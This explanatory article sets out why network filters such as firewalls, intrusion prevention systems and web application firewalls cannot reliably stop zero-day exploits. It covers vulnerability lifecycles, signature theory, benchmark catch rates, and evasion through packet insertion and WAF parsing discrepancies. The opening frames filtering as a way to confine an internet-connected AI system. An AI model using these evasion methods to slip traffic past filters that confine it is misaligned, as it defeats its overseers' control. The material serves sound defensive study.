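# Why network filters cannot reliably stop zero-day exploits, and how one flaw spreads through identical software

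## Vulnerabilities, exploits and network filters

A network filter is a device or service that inspects traffic between machines and allows or blocks it. Firewalls are the best-known kind. Organisations put filters between their computers and the internet, and often between internal systems, because the software they depend on has flaws.

Most filters work by recognising something suspicious, such as an address that should not be connecting, a string of characters seen in earlier break-ins, or a request far longer than usual. This section examines the claims that a filter cannot reliably recognise an attack on a flaw unknown to the defenders, and that one such attack works on every machine running the same software, so missing it once can lead to thousands of compromises. Both claims matter to anyone who runs a website or a hospital network, and to anyone who wants to let a capable AI system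 use the internet while keeping it confined, since filtering its traffic is an obvious way to try to do that.

### One request, from browser to application

Suppose a reader searches for a title in a public library's online catalogue. The browser writes a short text, called a request, that names the requested page and includes the search words and details such as which page of results to show. It encrypts the request, splits it into packets, labels each packet with the sender's and receiver's addresses, and sends them.

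At the edge of the library's network, the packets reach a packet firewall, which reads their labels. Simple packet filters compare addresses and similar details with a list of rules. They do not analyse what is inside a packet, as Radack (2009) explains in *Protecting Information Systems with Firewalls*, a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The reader's packets are ordinary web traffic bound for the library's web server, so they pass.

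A web application firewall (WAF) sits behind the firewall and inspects web requests before they reach an application. *TrustZero* (2025), a design for a security architecture, uses the open-source WAF ModSecurity as a reverse proxy, a common arrangement in which the WAF receives each request in the server's place, checks it against its rules, forwards it, and checks the reply on the way back. The library has to decrypt the traffic at or before the WAF, because a filter cannot inspect the contents of traffic that is still encrypted.

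The WAF now has the full text of the request, but not the application that will process it. The catalogue program splits the request into parts, checks whether the reader is logged in, queries a database and composes a page. The request's effect depends on the program's code and on what its memory and database hold at that moment.

Suppose a programmer's mistake makes the catalogue fail to hide staff-only records, including borrowers' home addresses, when a request asks for page zero of the results. Nobody has noticed the mistake because results start at page one. It is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that lets some input make the software do what its owner forbids. An exploit is an input, or sequence of inputs, that makes use of a vulnerability, and here it is a request for page zero. The request that reaches the WAF differs from the day's other searches only in having a 0 where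 they have a 1. In many other programs, page zero is the first page and asking for it does no harm. Whether the request does harm depends on the code that handles it, and the WAF has access only to the request's bytes.

Real flaws are rarely this simple, though skipped checks are common. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026), Google's review of the previous year's zero-days, attributes roughly 35% of them to memory errors, where malformed input makes a program read or write data in the wrong place. Much of the rest came from faulty permission checks, input that a program wrongly runs as a command, and insecure designs. Insecure designs are hard even for the software's makers to detect, because the program is behaving as they designed it.

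### The life of a vulnerability

*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes a flaw's life as a series of dates, which the library's flaw can illustrate. The software company introduces the flaw when it ships the version with the skipped check (*t*<sub>v</sub>). Attackers find it and begin to exploit it (*t*<sub>e</sub>). The company discovers it (*t*<sub>d</sub>), perhaps from a customer's odd logs. Somebody discloses it to the public (*t*<sub>0</sub>). Security firms release rules that detect the exploit (*t*<sub>s</sub>), and the company releases a patch, a corrected version of the code (*t*<sub>p</sub>). The flaw stops being a threat only when every library has installed the patch (*t*<sub>a</sub>).

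Part of this order is fixed. In their model the company cannot patch a flaw before discovering it, and installation finishes after release:

*t*<sub>a</sub> > *t*<sub>p</sub> ≥ *t*<sub>d</sub> > *t*<sub>v</sub>

The order of the other events can vary. Bilge and Dumitras note that in most cases nobody can tell whether the attackers or the company found the flaw first. *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, describes other variations. A company that runs its software on its own servers can prepare and install a fix without the public hearing of the flaw. Companies sometimes include a fix in an update without announcing it. Publishing an exploit and observing an attack are also separate events, because a criminal group may use a private exploit for months, while attackers may never use a published one.

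A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the software's maintainer knows of it or has a fix. The word also covers an exploit for such a vulnerability. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* traces the name to the number of days the vendor has known about the flaw. Definitions vary. NIST's glossary entry *zero day attack* requires a "previously unknown" vulnerability but does not specify to whom it was unknown. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three current meanings of "zero-day attack": an attack before the vendor is aware of the flaw, before a fix is available, or before the public is aware. Suppose the catalogue's maker announces the page-zero flaw on Monday, attacks begin on Tuesday and the patch arrives on Friday. Google's team would call the flaw a zero-day because it counts any flaw exploited before a public patch, but Bilge and Dumitras would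 not, because they count only exploitation before disclosure.

Disclosure matters most for filters because from that day anyone who writes filter rules knows what to look for. Some rule writers learn sooner, since Bilge and Dumitras describe security firms that pay researchers for unpublished exploits to build filters against them. On the disclosure-based definition, the zero-day period runs from *t*<sub>e</sub> to *t*<sub>0</sub>, but exposure continues until *t*<sub>a</sub>, often much later. "Zero-day" describes what people know about a flaw, so the zero-day period ends at disclosure even though every installed copy of the catalogue is unchanged.

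Disclosure can make things worse for a while, because attackers read the same announcements as defenders. They can also compare the old version of a program with the patched one to work out what changed. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks on the flaws they studied grew by up to five orders of magnitude after disclosure. Owners who have not yet installed the patch then face many more attackers than before.

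Some owners never install available patches. CERT/CC uses the name "forever day" for a flaw that will stay unpatched indefinitely because the vendor has stopped supporting the product, the vendor no longer exists, or the owner has decided against the update. Owners of industrial and safety-critical equipment decide against updates more often than ordinary offices do. *Windows of Vulnerability*, in which Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh presented an early life-cycle model, already reported systems that remained vulnerable long after fixes were available.

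How long each stage lasts is hard to establish. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined open records for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98% of them, but dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7%. The date on which a given organisation installed a patch, which ends its exposure and matters most to the people at risk, is not public.

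### The main kinds of filter

The packet firewall is the coarsest filter. It allows or blocks traffic by address, protocol and port, the number that identifies which service on a machine the traffic is for. Versions with "stateful inspection" also keep a table of open connections and block packets that do not fit any of them. Packet firewalls are good at blocking whole categories of traffic. Radack passes on NIST's advice to block all inbound and outbound traffic that the organisation's policy does not expressly permit. If the library's database accepts connections only from the catalogue server, an outsider cannot send it an exploit directly, whether or not anyone knows of the flaw.

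An intrusion prevention system inspects traffic in more depth. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) describes it as software that monitors events for signs of attacks and tries to stop those it finds. It can cut the connection, block the sender, or remove the harmful part and let the rest through. Network versions usually sit at the boundary between two networks and cover many protocols, from file transfer to web traffic. Administrators can usually switch off the prevention features, which leaves an intrusion detection system that only raises alarms.

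The WAF specialises in web requests, so it can apply finer rules to them, such as which characters may appear in a search box. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, describes its managed rules in *Detecting zero-days before zero-day* (2023). They consist of over 320 signatures, which its analysts refined over thirteen years. Each signature is a pattern that marks a request as an attack.

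An egress filter inspects traffic leaving a machine and limits what the software inside can reach. The catalogue server has no reason to open connections to strangers' computers, so the library can block them, which makes it harder for an intruder who takes over the server to fetch tools or send files out. The page-zero exploit needs no such connection, because the server sends the borrowers' addresses back in its ordinary reply to an ordinary request. The library has to allow these replies for the catalogue to work.

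All of these filters are software and have flaws of their own. Of the 90 zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted for 2025, 21 were in security and networking products. These devices are exposed to the internet by design, and most cannot run the monitoring tools that defenders install on ordinary computers, so a compromise is hard to notice.

### What filters do well

Most attacks on the internet are not new, and filters stop a great many of them. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) tested the filter ModSecurity, with a standard public rule set at its default level, in front of a test application. A commercial scanning tool generated 901 attempts at SQL injection, in which text typed into a form ends up as a command to the database. The filter caught 792 of them (87.9%) and let 109 through, although defenders have known about this class of attack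 for decades. The test used only one scanner, one application and one class of attack, and its purpose was to provide a baseline for a rival detector, but it gives a fair idea of how well an ordinary filter works.

The library could make the filter more sensitive, but the filter would then probably produce more false positives, which are pieces of legitimate traffic that it blocks or flags. Scarfone and Mell state that no system of this kind can eliminate both missed attacks and false positives, and that in most cases reducing one increases the other. The default level in the ModSecurity test is meant to keep false positives down. A stricter level might catch more of the 109 but also block a reader's search for a book with an apostrophe in its title.

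Filters also give owners time to install a patch. Once the page-zero flaw is public, the library can add a rule that rejects any request for page zero, known as a virtual patch, and keep it there while staff test the real patch and arrange to install it. The *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security, recommends the practice but warns that the rule helps only with traffic the filter inspects and variants of the attack the rule recognises, and that the flaw itself remains. Such a rule may prevent a break-in while an owner takes two weeks to install an update, but nobody can write it until someone knows about the flaw.

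### What "reliably" means

Filters do sometimes stop zero-days. Cloudflare supplements its signatures with a classifier, a statistical model trained on past attacks, which scores each request by how likely it is to be malicious. In June 2023, four vulnerabilities became public in Sitecore, a system for managing websites. None matched Cloudflare's signatures at the time of the announcement, but the classifier flagged exploits for all four. Cloudflare chose this example from its own records. The company says the classifier does well on attacks that resemble earlier ones, but that it still has work to do on attacks with "brand new never seen before syntax".

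Filters may therefore stop some zero-day exploits, but they cannot reliably stop an attacker who can adapt and keep trying. A catch rate measured on a fixed set of attacks does not show how well a filter works against such an attacker. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt has an independent chance of getting through, the probability that the attacker succeeds at least once in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

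A filter that bans a sender after the first few failures improves those odds for the defender, at least while the attacker has to practise on the live system. Often the attacker doesn't have to, because ModSecurity is free to download and anyone can buy a commercial filter. An attacker can set one up at home, alter the exploit until it passes, and send the library only the version that worked. If a thousand other libraries run the same catalogue behind the same filter, the attacker has to do this testing only once.

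## What a filtering rule can recognise

A filter, however complicated its rules, is a function that labels every input "pass" or "block". For a given vulnerability, let V be the set of inputs that drive the program into a state its owner forbids. A perfect filter for this vulnerability blocks every input in V and nothing else. Any input in V that a filter passes is a missed attack, and any input outside V that it blocks is a false positive.

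Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, made this precise. They treat a vulnerability as a program P together with a condition c that describes the forbidden states, for example that the program writes outside the memory it has reserved. When P runs on an input x it executes a sequence of instructions, the trace T(P, x). V is the set of inputs whose trace meets the condition:

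V = {x : T(P, x) satisfies c}

A filter on the network normally has x to work with, but not P.

### One buffer and two kinds of signature

Suppose the library's server runs a small program that receives messages from the self-service loan machines. Each message begins with one byte that gives the length of the text, from 0 to 255, and the text follows. The program sets aside 64 bytes of memory, called a buffer, reads the length byte, and copies that many bytes into the buffer. The programmer assumed that no machine would send more than 64 bytes of text, so the program doesn't check the length. A message with a length of 200 therefore overwrites 136 bytes of neighbouring memory, which may hold values that decide what the program does next. An attacker who chooses those bytes may be able to take over the program.

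Somebody sends such a message, and the library's analyst captures a copy. The analyst notices an odd string of twenty bytes in it and writes a rule to block every message containing that string. This is an exploit signature, a rule that matches the form of one known attack. It takes minutes to write and will hardly ever block a real note, because twenty arbitrary bytes seldom recur by chance. But the attacker can change most of the message without losing its effect. The number of possible 200-byte texts has 482 digits, and every one of them overruns the buffer. Most would only crash the program, but those that would give the attacker control are still far too many to list. Brumley and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that tools for generating such variants automatically were already public.

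A better rule blocks any message whose length byte is above 64. This is a vulnerability signature, a rule that matches every input able to trigger one known flaw. It ignores the message's text, so an attacker can't evade it by rewriting the text. However, the analyst can't work out the limit of 64 from the captured message alone. From a 200-byte attack, the analyst can guess that 200 is too long, but someone has to examine the program to learn that 65 is too long as well.

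Nobody could have written either rule before the flaw was discovered. Writing the exploit signature requires a sample of the attack. Writing the vulnerability signature requires knowing the size of the buffer and that the program never checks it, and nobody could infer either from the message format, which allows lengths up to 255. An administrator could impose a limit anyway, but would have to guess the number. A limit of 100 would still let an attacker use lengths 65 to 100, and a limit of 40 would block legitimate notes. An administrator with good reason to choose exactly 64 would already have found the flaw and could ask for a corrected program.

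*Shield* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2004) describes a system built by Microsoft researchers whose filters are "vulnerability-specific, exploit-generic", meaning that each one targets a flaw rather than a particular attack on it. The rule for the flaw behind Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft's database server, matches any packet that is sent to a particular port and exceeds the vulnerable buffer's size limit. Other flaws are harder to describe because a message is dangerous only at one point in a conversation, such as after the two sides have agreed on a session. Shield therefore tracks the state of the conversation and examines a message closely only when the vulnerable code would be about to handle it.

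To find out how many real flaws could be filtered this way, Wang and colleagues reviewed all 49 security bulletins that Microsoft's response centre published in 2003. Six concerned flaws that no network traffic could reach. Another 24 required a user to do something, such as open a file or visit a website, and these were usually hard to shield. The remaining 19 were flaws in servers, of which 12 were buffer overruns and easy to shield. Those 12 made up only a quarter of the year's bulletins, but they were also the only flaws in the list that a worm could have used to spread by itself.

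Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a Shield vulnerability signature also reveals the flaw to attackers. Anyone who reads "block lengths above 64" learns what to send to a server that has not yet installed the rule.

### When the attack is a well-formed request

Some flaws give a filter even less to recognise. Suppose the library's website shows a reader's loan history when the browser sends an account number, but the programmer forgot to check that the account belongs to the logged-in reader. A request for account 4172 is legitimate when it comes from the account's owner and an attack when it comes from another reader. The two requests differ only in the token that identifies the login, and the token is valid in both.

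V is now a set of pairs, each made of a request and the state of the server that receives it. To identify the attacks, the filter would need an up-to-date table of which login owns which account, along with the check that the programmer left out. It would then duplicate part of the application. Wang and colleagues came to the same conclusion about flaws deep in a program's logic, which Shield could not easily cover without replicating that logic in the network. Their example was a web page containing a script, which the filter would probably have to run to find out what it does.

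The page-zero flaw in the library's catalogue was also a skipped check, but a simple rule could cover it once it was public because no reader needs to request page zero. A similar rule can't cover the loan-history flaw, because every account number has a legitimate use. The library could still block the loan-history page entirely until a patch arrives, and may well decide to, but readers would lose the feature in the meantime.

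### Accuracy against speed

Even where V depends only on the message, it can be written in more than one way. Brumley and colleagues compared three forms of vulnerability signature.

A Turing machine signature, named after the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a program. It combines the parts of the vulnerable software that lead to the flaw with a test for the forbidden state. For the loan machines' messages, the filter would run the copying code and report an exploit when the code tried to write a 65th byte. Such a signature can be exact, but some inputs may keep a loop in the program running for a very long time or for ever, which delays the filter's decision on the message.

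A symbolic constraint signature replaces the program with a set of formulas about the input, such as "the first byte is greater than 64". The formulas contain no loops, so evaluating them always finishes. A tool produces them by unrolling each loop in the program into a fixed number of steps, so they may miss an attack if the real loop can run longer.

Many filters use regular expressions, which are patterns of characters. Matching is fast, but a regular expression cannot do general counting or arithmetic. It can cover the 64-byte flaw by listing the 191 length values above 64. If an earlier field in the message set the size of the buffer, the rule would have to compare two numbers, which a regular expression cannot do compactly.

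| Form of signature | Accuracy | Time to match an input |
|---|---|---|
| Turing machine | Can be exact | No upper limit |
| Symbolic constraint | Approximates loops and changes to memory | Always ends; polynomial in the signature's size |
| Regular expression | Lowest of the three | Proportional to the signature's size |

A signature that only approximates V must either miss some attacks or flag some harmless traffic, and Brumley and colleagues chose to miss some attacks. Their prototype generated a signature from a compiled program and one sample exploit by analysing the path the exploit took through the code. The signature for a flaw in BIND, a widely used domain name server, produced no false positives on a million real requests.

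Missed attacks were the greater problem. The prototype also wrote a rule for a small web server that overflowed on very long file names. Attackers could reach that flaw through GET or HEAD requests. The sample exploit used GET, and the rule matched only GET, so it missed attacks that used HEAD. Caballero, Liang and colleagues reported in 2009 that generated signatures had limited coverage and that small variations in an exploit often got past them. They built a tool that explored more of the paths leading to a flaw. Like the earlier prototype, it was meant for known flaws.

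### What the impossibility theorems do and do not rule out

Mathematical proofs that perfect detection is impossible are less relevant to why filters fail than they seem, though people sometimes cite them as the reason.

Fred Cohen, who did some of the earliest research on computer viruses in the 1980s, proved that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it is a virus. If such a detector existed, somebody could write a program that runs the detector on its own code and spreads only if the detector classifies it as harmless. The detector would be wrong either way, because the program would spread if classified as harmless and would not spread if classified as a virus.

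Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, is much broader. If some programs have a certain property of what they compute and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. Brumley and colleagues apply this to filters and conclude that no form of signature weaker than a Turing machine can describe every vulnerability without misses or false positives.

No filter can determine, for every program and input, whether the input is an attack that leads the program into a forbidden state. If one could, we could take any computation that stays within its own memory and add a final instruction that writes outside it. The forbidden write would happen if and only if the computation finished, so the filter could determine whether any computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

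All of these results concern a single procedure that has to be right about every program, with no limit on memory or running time. They allow a perfect filter for a particular flaw in one program, such as "Block lengths above 64" for the loan machines' flaw. They also allow a filter that is sometimes wrong. For example, a filter could run each message through an instrumented copy of the program for one second, and block the message if the copy made a forbidden write or had not finished by then. If the copy were faithful, the filter would never miss an attack of this type, but it would also block some harmless messages.

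Such a filter would catch even zero-days. Brumley and colleagues note that the condition c has to be stated only once for each type of flaw, and "no writes outside reserved memory" covers overruns that nobody has discovered. But the filter would need an exact copy of every application behind it, in the same state as the original, and an owner who has a checked copy of a program might as well run that copy instead. The filter also wouldn't protect the loan histories, because no general condition specifies which reader may see which account.

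In practice, therefore, the obstacle is that the rule writer does not know V. Once somebody finds the flaw, the rule is often short, and in the buffer example it is a single comparison. Until then, the information needed to write the rule is in the program's code, but nobody has noticed it.

### Writing rules for known flaws

Knowing about an attack does not guarantee a good rule either. In *How It's Made*, Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026) had 60 people, most of them apparently master's students in cybersecurity, write rules in workshops for Suricata, an open-source intrusion detection system. The participants received recordings of malicious and harmless traffic and could test their rules on them as often as they liked. The researchers also ran every rule on hidden recordings of newer or less common versions of the same behaviour. The 3,146 valid rules had a mean precision of 0.84, so most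 alerts were correct, but a mean recall of 0.59, so they missed about two fifths of the malicious recordings. Three professionals who took part reached a recall of only 0.65.

One exercise concerned a page that discloses a web server's configuration. An obvious rule looks for the page's usual name in the request. It misses requests that encode the name or reach the same function through a page with a different name, and it raises alarms about failed attempts. A better rule looks for the page's title in the server's reply, and it made no errors on any of the recordings. This rule is much like a vulnerability signature, and the first like an exploit signature, because the better rule describes what every successful attack has in common. Participants often didn't find the better rule. About half submitted nothing further once a rule passed the visible tests, and most of the rest made no consistent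 improvement.

Automation helps with the volume of rules to be written. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon's security staff face far more flaws than they can handle by hand. The main US vulnerability database added over 48,000 entries in 2025, and the severe ones alone came to more than 15 times the number of rules an internal team could write. The RuleForge tool uses language models to draft rules, but it usually starts from a structured description of a published flaw. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents a tool that turns published exploits into rules for searching a system's logs. Its rules found attacks on 43 of 45 flaws, but they found evidence of the exploit itself for only 12. The other detections depended on rules about the request, which can also match ordinary visits to the vulnerable part of a site.

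### Rules for whole families of attack

Defenders can write some filtering rules before a flaw is known. Attacks on different programs often resemble each other, because attackers want similar things and reuse methods that worked before. Generic rules look for these shared features, such as pieces of a database command in a search box or a file path that leads outside the folder where it started.

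For the loan machines, a generic rule might block any message containing a run of machine instructions, since an attacker who overruns a buffer often wants the program to execute code carried in the message. That rule could have stopped some attacks on the 64-byte flaw years before anyone knew of it. It would miss an attack that only overwrites a stored value, such as a flag that identifies the sender as an administrator. It might also block a harmless message containing similar bytes.

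Generic rules do catch new attacks in practice. In *Zero day attack protection*, a message to the mailing list of the intrusion detection system Snort, Esler (2013) wrote that when the rule team studied a new vulnerability, it "quite often" found that an existing rule already covered it. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* reports that its rules for denial-of-service flaws in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, already covered further flaws of the same kind when researchers disclosed them. F5, another filter vendor, argues for signatures that target classes of attack behaviour, using React2Shell, a critical React flaw from December 2025, as its example. But HAProxy told customers who relied on the OWASP Core Rule Set, a public collection of mostly generic rules, that their protection against React2Shell depended on which version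 they had installed. Generic rules therefore need updating too, and a customer with last year's set may have less protection than a vendor's case study suggests.

A generic rule blocks a set of inputs that its writer compiled from past attacks. Whether it blocks the next attack depends on whether the attacker behaves like previous ones. The rule may well catch someone who sends one standard exploit to thousands of sites. An attacker who has found a new flaw and has time to prepare can look for an input that exploits the flaw but is outside the blocked set.

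Defenders could write broader rules, but false positives limit how broad those rules can be. Cloudflare handles more than 64 million web requests a second at peak. At that volume, a rule that wrongly blocked one request in a million would turn away 64 legitimate requests every second. Cloudflare therefore keeps its signatures narrow and says they "only match things we know and are 100% sure about". It uses a machine-learning classifier to try to catch attacks that the signatures miss.

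### How much filters catch

Signatures can detect some zero-day attacks. In *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, Holm (2014) gave Snort an old official rule set and launched 356 severe attacks. Of these, 183 were new to the rules, and Snort detected 17% of them on average. It detected 54% of the 173 attacks that the rules should in theory have covered. Textbooks often deny that signatures can detect zero-days at all, and *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey, still lists this among their limitations.

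Holm then examined how the tool had detected the zero-day attacks, how prone the responsible rules were to false alarms, and how easily an attacker could evade them. He conservatively estimated the zero-day detection rate at 8.2%, or about one attack in twelve. The experiment is old, so its percentages are a poor guide to filters sold today. The comparison is still useful because the same tool did about three times as well on attacks its rule writers had been able to study. It also missed nearly half of those, so ignorance of the flaw cannot have been the only reason it missed attacks.

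Security companies have since published larger benchmarks. Miggo Security's *Beat the Bypass*, released in December 2025, tested leading WAFs on more than 360 vulnerabilities, and 52% of the exploits got past the default rules. Miggo chose flaws that a WAF should be able to stop, and says real attackers' variations would raise the figure. All the flaws were public, published between January 2024 and October 2025 according to ThreatCluster's *Default WAF Rules Inadequate Against Major CVE Exploits*. The benchmark therefore measures how well generic and default rules stop exploits of known flaws, and the result for zero-days might be worse.

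Miggo also reports that rules tailored to each vulnerability would have stopped most of the exploits that the default rules missed. Miggo sells a product that writes such rules, so this claim calls for caution, and its summaries give different results. In one, tailored rules raise total coverage to about 91%. In another, they stop about 91% of the exploits that the default rules missed, which would bring total coverage to about 95%. Either figure supports the view that a specific rule works better than a generic one, but nobody can write a specific rule for a flaw that has not yet been described.

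Catch rates also vary greatly with the choice of attacks. The Core Rule Set caught 87.9% of the SQL injection attempts in the ModSecurity test described earlier. *Enhanced Web Payload Classification Using WAMM* (2025), a paper written to present a rival classifier, tested the same family of rules on a different collection that included disguised attacks. It reports that the classifier did better on SQL injection by 67.61%. Whether that means percentage points or a relative gain, the rule set can have caught no more than about 60% of the attempts.

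Outside laboratories report higher numbers. SecureIQLab compared 12 cloud WAF products in 2026, and AMTSO, which sets standards for security tests, lists the comparison as compliant in *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application and API Protection CyberRisk Methodology v5.0* (2026). The average security score was 86.80%, up 12 points in a year, according to TechTarget's *12 cloud WAAP solutions ranked* (2026). Imperva's product stopped every attack with no false positives, according to *SecureIQLab 2026 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Validation Report* (2026), published by Imperva's owner, Thales.

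A perfect score here is compatible with Miggo's 52% failure rate because the two tests measured different things. SecureIQLab mapped its 1,608 attacks to OWASP's lists of common risks, according to Prophaze (2026), one of the tested vendors. Those lists name the well-known families of attack that generic rules are written to catch. The test also included 1,487 harmless inputs. If these were a random sample of real traffic, a filter that blocked none of them could still have a false-positive rate of up to about one in 500, which is far too high for a network like Cloudflare's.

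Firewalls score lower when testers disguise the attacks. In March 2026, SecureIQLab (2026) published a separate test of 12 cloud firewalls, using over 4,500 attacks. Overall scores ranged from 36.3% to 98.5%, and the average for resisting advanced evasion was below 50%. CyberRatings, another testing organisation, used 2,028 samples of attacks on widely exploited flaws and another 2,500 attacks that used 27 evasion techniques. Inside Cybersecurity reported that Google's cloud firewall blocked 96.60% of the exploits but received an overall score of 0% because it let several critical evasions through.

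## When the filter and the application read a request differently

A filter can have the right rule and still miss the attack. Before it applies its rules, it has to parse the message, working out where each part begins and ends and what that part is for. The application then parses the same bytes with different code. A parsing discrepancy occurs when the two interpret the same bytes differently. The rule "Block lengths above 64" protects the program that serves the loan machines only if the filter and the program identify the same byte as the length.

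### Insertion and evasion

*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) describes two ways to deliberately cause such a disagreement with an intrusion detection system that watches copies of passing traffic. Suppose the library has such a system, and it raises an alarm at the word HEIST. A sender can split the word into one-letter packets, which the receiving machine will put back in order.

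In an insertion attack, the filter accepts data that the target rejects. The sender adds an extra packet after the E. This packet carries an X and a wrong checksum, a number that receivers use to detect damage in transit. The target discards the packet and reads HEIST. A filter that doesn't verify checksums keeps the packet and reads HEXIST, which matches no rule.

In an evasion attack, the target accepts data that the filter rejects. If the packet containing the E has an irregularity that the target tolerates and the filter doesn't, the filter reads HIST while the target reads HEIST.

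Making a filter stricter prevents some insertions but allows more evasions, and making it more lenient does the opposite. To prevent both, a filter must be exactly as strict as the machine it protects, and machines differ. When two fragments of a packet overlapped and contained different data for the same positions, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the older data, while Linux and 4.4BSD sometimes let newer data replace it. A filter in front of both kinds of machine needs information about which machine each packet is for and how that machine handles overlaps.

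A filter can't always tell from the packets alone whether the target will receive them. Each packet carries a limit on how many routers may forward it, so a packet can reach the filter but expire before it reaches the target. A target that has run out of memory also drops packets that the filter has already counted as delivered.

Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular products with a web attack. All four recognised it in its ordinary form, but none did when the same request arrived in fragmented packets. One of them, a monitoring engine called NFR, could reassemble fragments but failed to find the attack in a connection that used them. Vendors could fix bugs like these, but several other problems had no obvious solution for a system that only monitors traffic. Such a system also "fails open", meaning that an attacker who crashes or overloads it can carry on unmonitored.

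### Rewriting the traffic

Another approach is to remove the ambiguity before the traffic reaches the filter. *Network Intrusion Detection: Evasion, Traffic Normalization, and End-to-End Protocol Semantics* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) proposes a traffic normaliser, a device that sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites it so that it has only one interpretation. If two packets contain different data for the same position in a message, the normaliser can replace the second version with the first. The target then receives only one version, so it doesn't matter how the target would have resolved the conflict.

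A filter could instead follow every possible reading, but the number of readings grows too fast. In an example from the paper, a four-letter word arrives with two versions of each letter, so it has 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 readings, including "root", "nice" and "rice". With twenty letters, there would be more than a million.

Handley and colleagues went through the packet headers field by field, identified 73 normalisations and built 54 of them into a program called norm. On an inexpensive PC, norm processed about 101,000 packets of recorded traffic per second, compared with 727,000 when it only copied the packets. They judged this fast enough for a site like theirs, with a 100-megabit connection.

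Normalisation can also disrupt legitimate traffic. Raising every packet's router limit keeps packets from expiring between the filter and the target, but it breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that works by letting packets expire. It can also let a packet caught in a routing loop circulate for ever. The normaliser has to hold fragments in memory until the rest arrive, so an attacker can tie up that memory by sending many fragments that never form a complete packet. Unlike a passive monitor, a normaliser can "fail closed" and stop traffic when it is overloaded, but the attacker may then be able to cut off the site's legitimate connections.

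Restarting a normaliser causes a subtler problem. When two machines open a connection, they agree on how to interpret a field that controls how much data the sender may transmit before hearing back. A normaliser that restarts mid-connection loses its record of that agreement and cannot reliably reconstruct it. It can avoid the problem by forbidding such agreements on all connections, which slows fast long-distance links, or by keeping a permanent record of every active connection.

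Some ambiguities survive this treatment. A sender can mark a character as urgent. If the sender marks the b in "robot", the receiving application may get either "robot" or "root", depending on one of the application's own settings. Handley and colleagues thought this case harmless in practice, because the applications they knew of kept one setting for a whole connection, so a filter could track both readings. But they had limited their project to the lower layers of the network because no filter can track the internal state of every application.

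A WAF that works as a reverse proxy avoids many of the packet-level problems. It assembles the packets into a request and opens its own connection to the application, so the application never receives the attacker's packets. But it usually passes on the attacker's request, and the WAF and the application can interpret the structure of that request differently.

### Discrepancies inside a web request

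The contents of a web form can be sent in several formats. JSON writes each field as a name and a value, and XML encloses fields in tags. The multipart format puts each field in its own section and places a separator between sections, which the sender chooses and declares at the top of the request. If the filter and the application disagree about the separator, they divide the request differently, and the filter may ignore a section that the application reads.

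Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLED*, searched for such disagreements with a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of varied inputs. It sent 373,670 requests through five WAFs to small test applications built with six common web frameworks. Each request contained a simple attack text that every filter had blocked in preliminary tests. The fuzzer changed only the structure around this text, for example by damaging a separator, moving a value outside its tags or altering the header that declares the format.

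The researchers counted an altered request as a bypass only if it got past the filter and the application then parsed it and found the attack text intact in one of the fields. The second condition mattered because filters often pass malformed requests that they can't parse, and most applications can't parse them either. Without it, the researchers say, they could have counted more than half of the altered requests as successes.

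They then removed every alteration that a bypass didn't need and discarded duplicates, which left 1,207 bypasses in 24 classes. JSON accounted for 557, multipart for 351 and XML for 299. The counts are per pair of filter and framework, so a trick that works on several pairs is counted several times. Dividing 1,207 by 373,670 therefore doesn't give a failure rate. Every framework in the study accepted at least one bypass, including the most downloaded parsing libraries for Node.js and Python.

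The paper is inconsistent about how many filters the researchers bypassed. Its abstract lists five, including Amazon's AWS WAF. But its table of tested filters marks AWS as not bypassed, a later passage mentions "the lack of successful bypasses against AWS WAF", and its account of vendors' responses covers only the other four. The researchers evidently tested five filters and bypassed four: Cloudflare, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud Armor and ModSecurity. They take the AWS result as evidence that proper parsing prevents these attacks. That is plausible, although several hours of fuzzing can't rule out parsing discrepancies in AWS.

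All the filters ran with default settings. The paper lists them as they stood in July 2024, so some of the bypasses have probably stopped working. Google treated the report as a high-priority vulnerability and paid a reward. Cloudflare confirmed the bypasses and said it was working on a fix. ModSecurity and Microsoft also acknowledged them, and Microsoft was already replacing the affected rule set with one that addresses them. Stricter rules might not have helped, because the filters already had rules that matched the attack text.

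Akhavani and colleagues tested whether websites accept multipart requests even when their own pages don't send them. They looked at "forgot password" pages on 100 popular websites and excluded about half of them for practical reasons. More than two thirds of the rest sent their forms in the web's ordinary form format. When the researchers converted those requests to multipart, over 90% of the sites responded as before. The test covered only a few dozen sites and one kind of page, and the researchers sent no attacks. Still, the result suggests that an attacker can often choose whichever format the filter parses worst, even if the site's own pages never use it.

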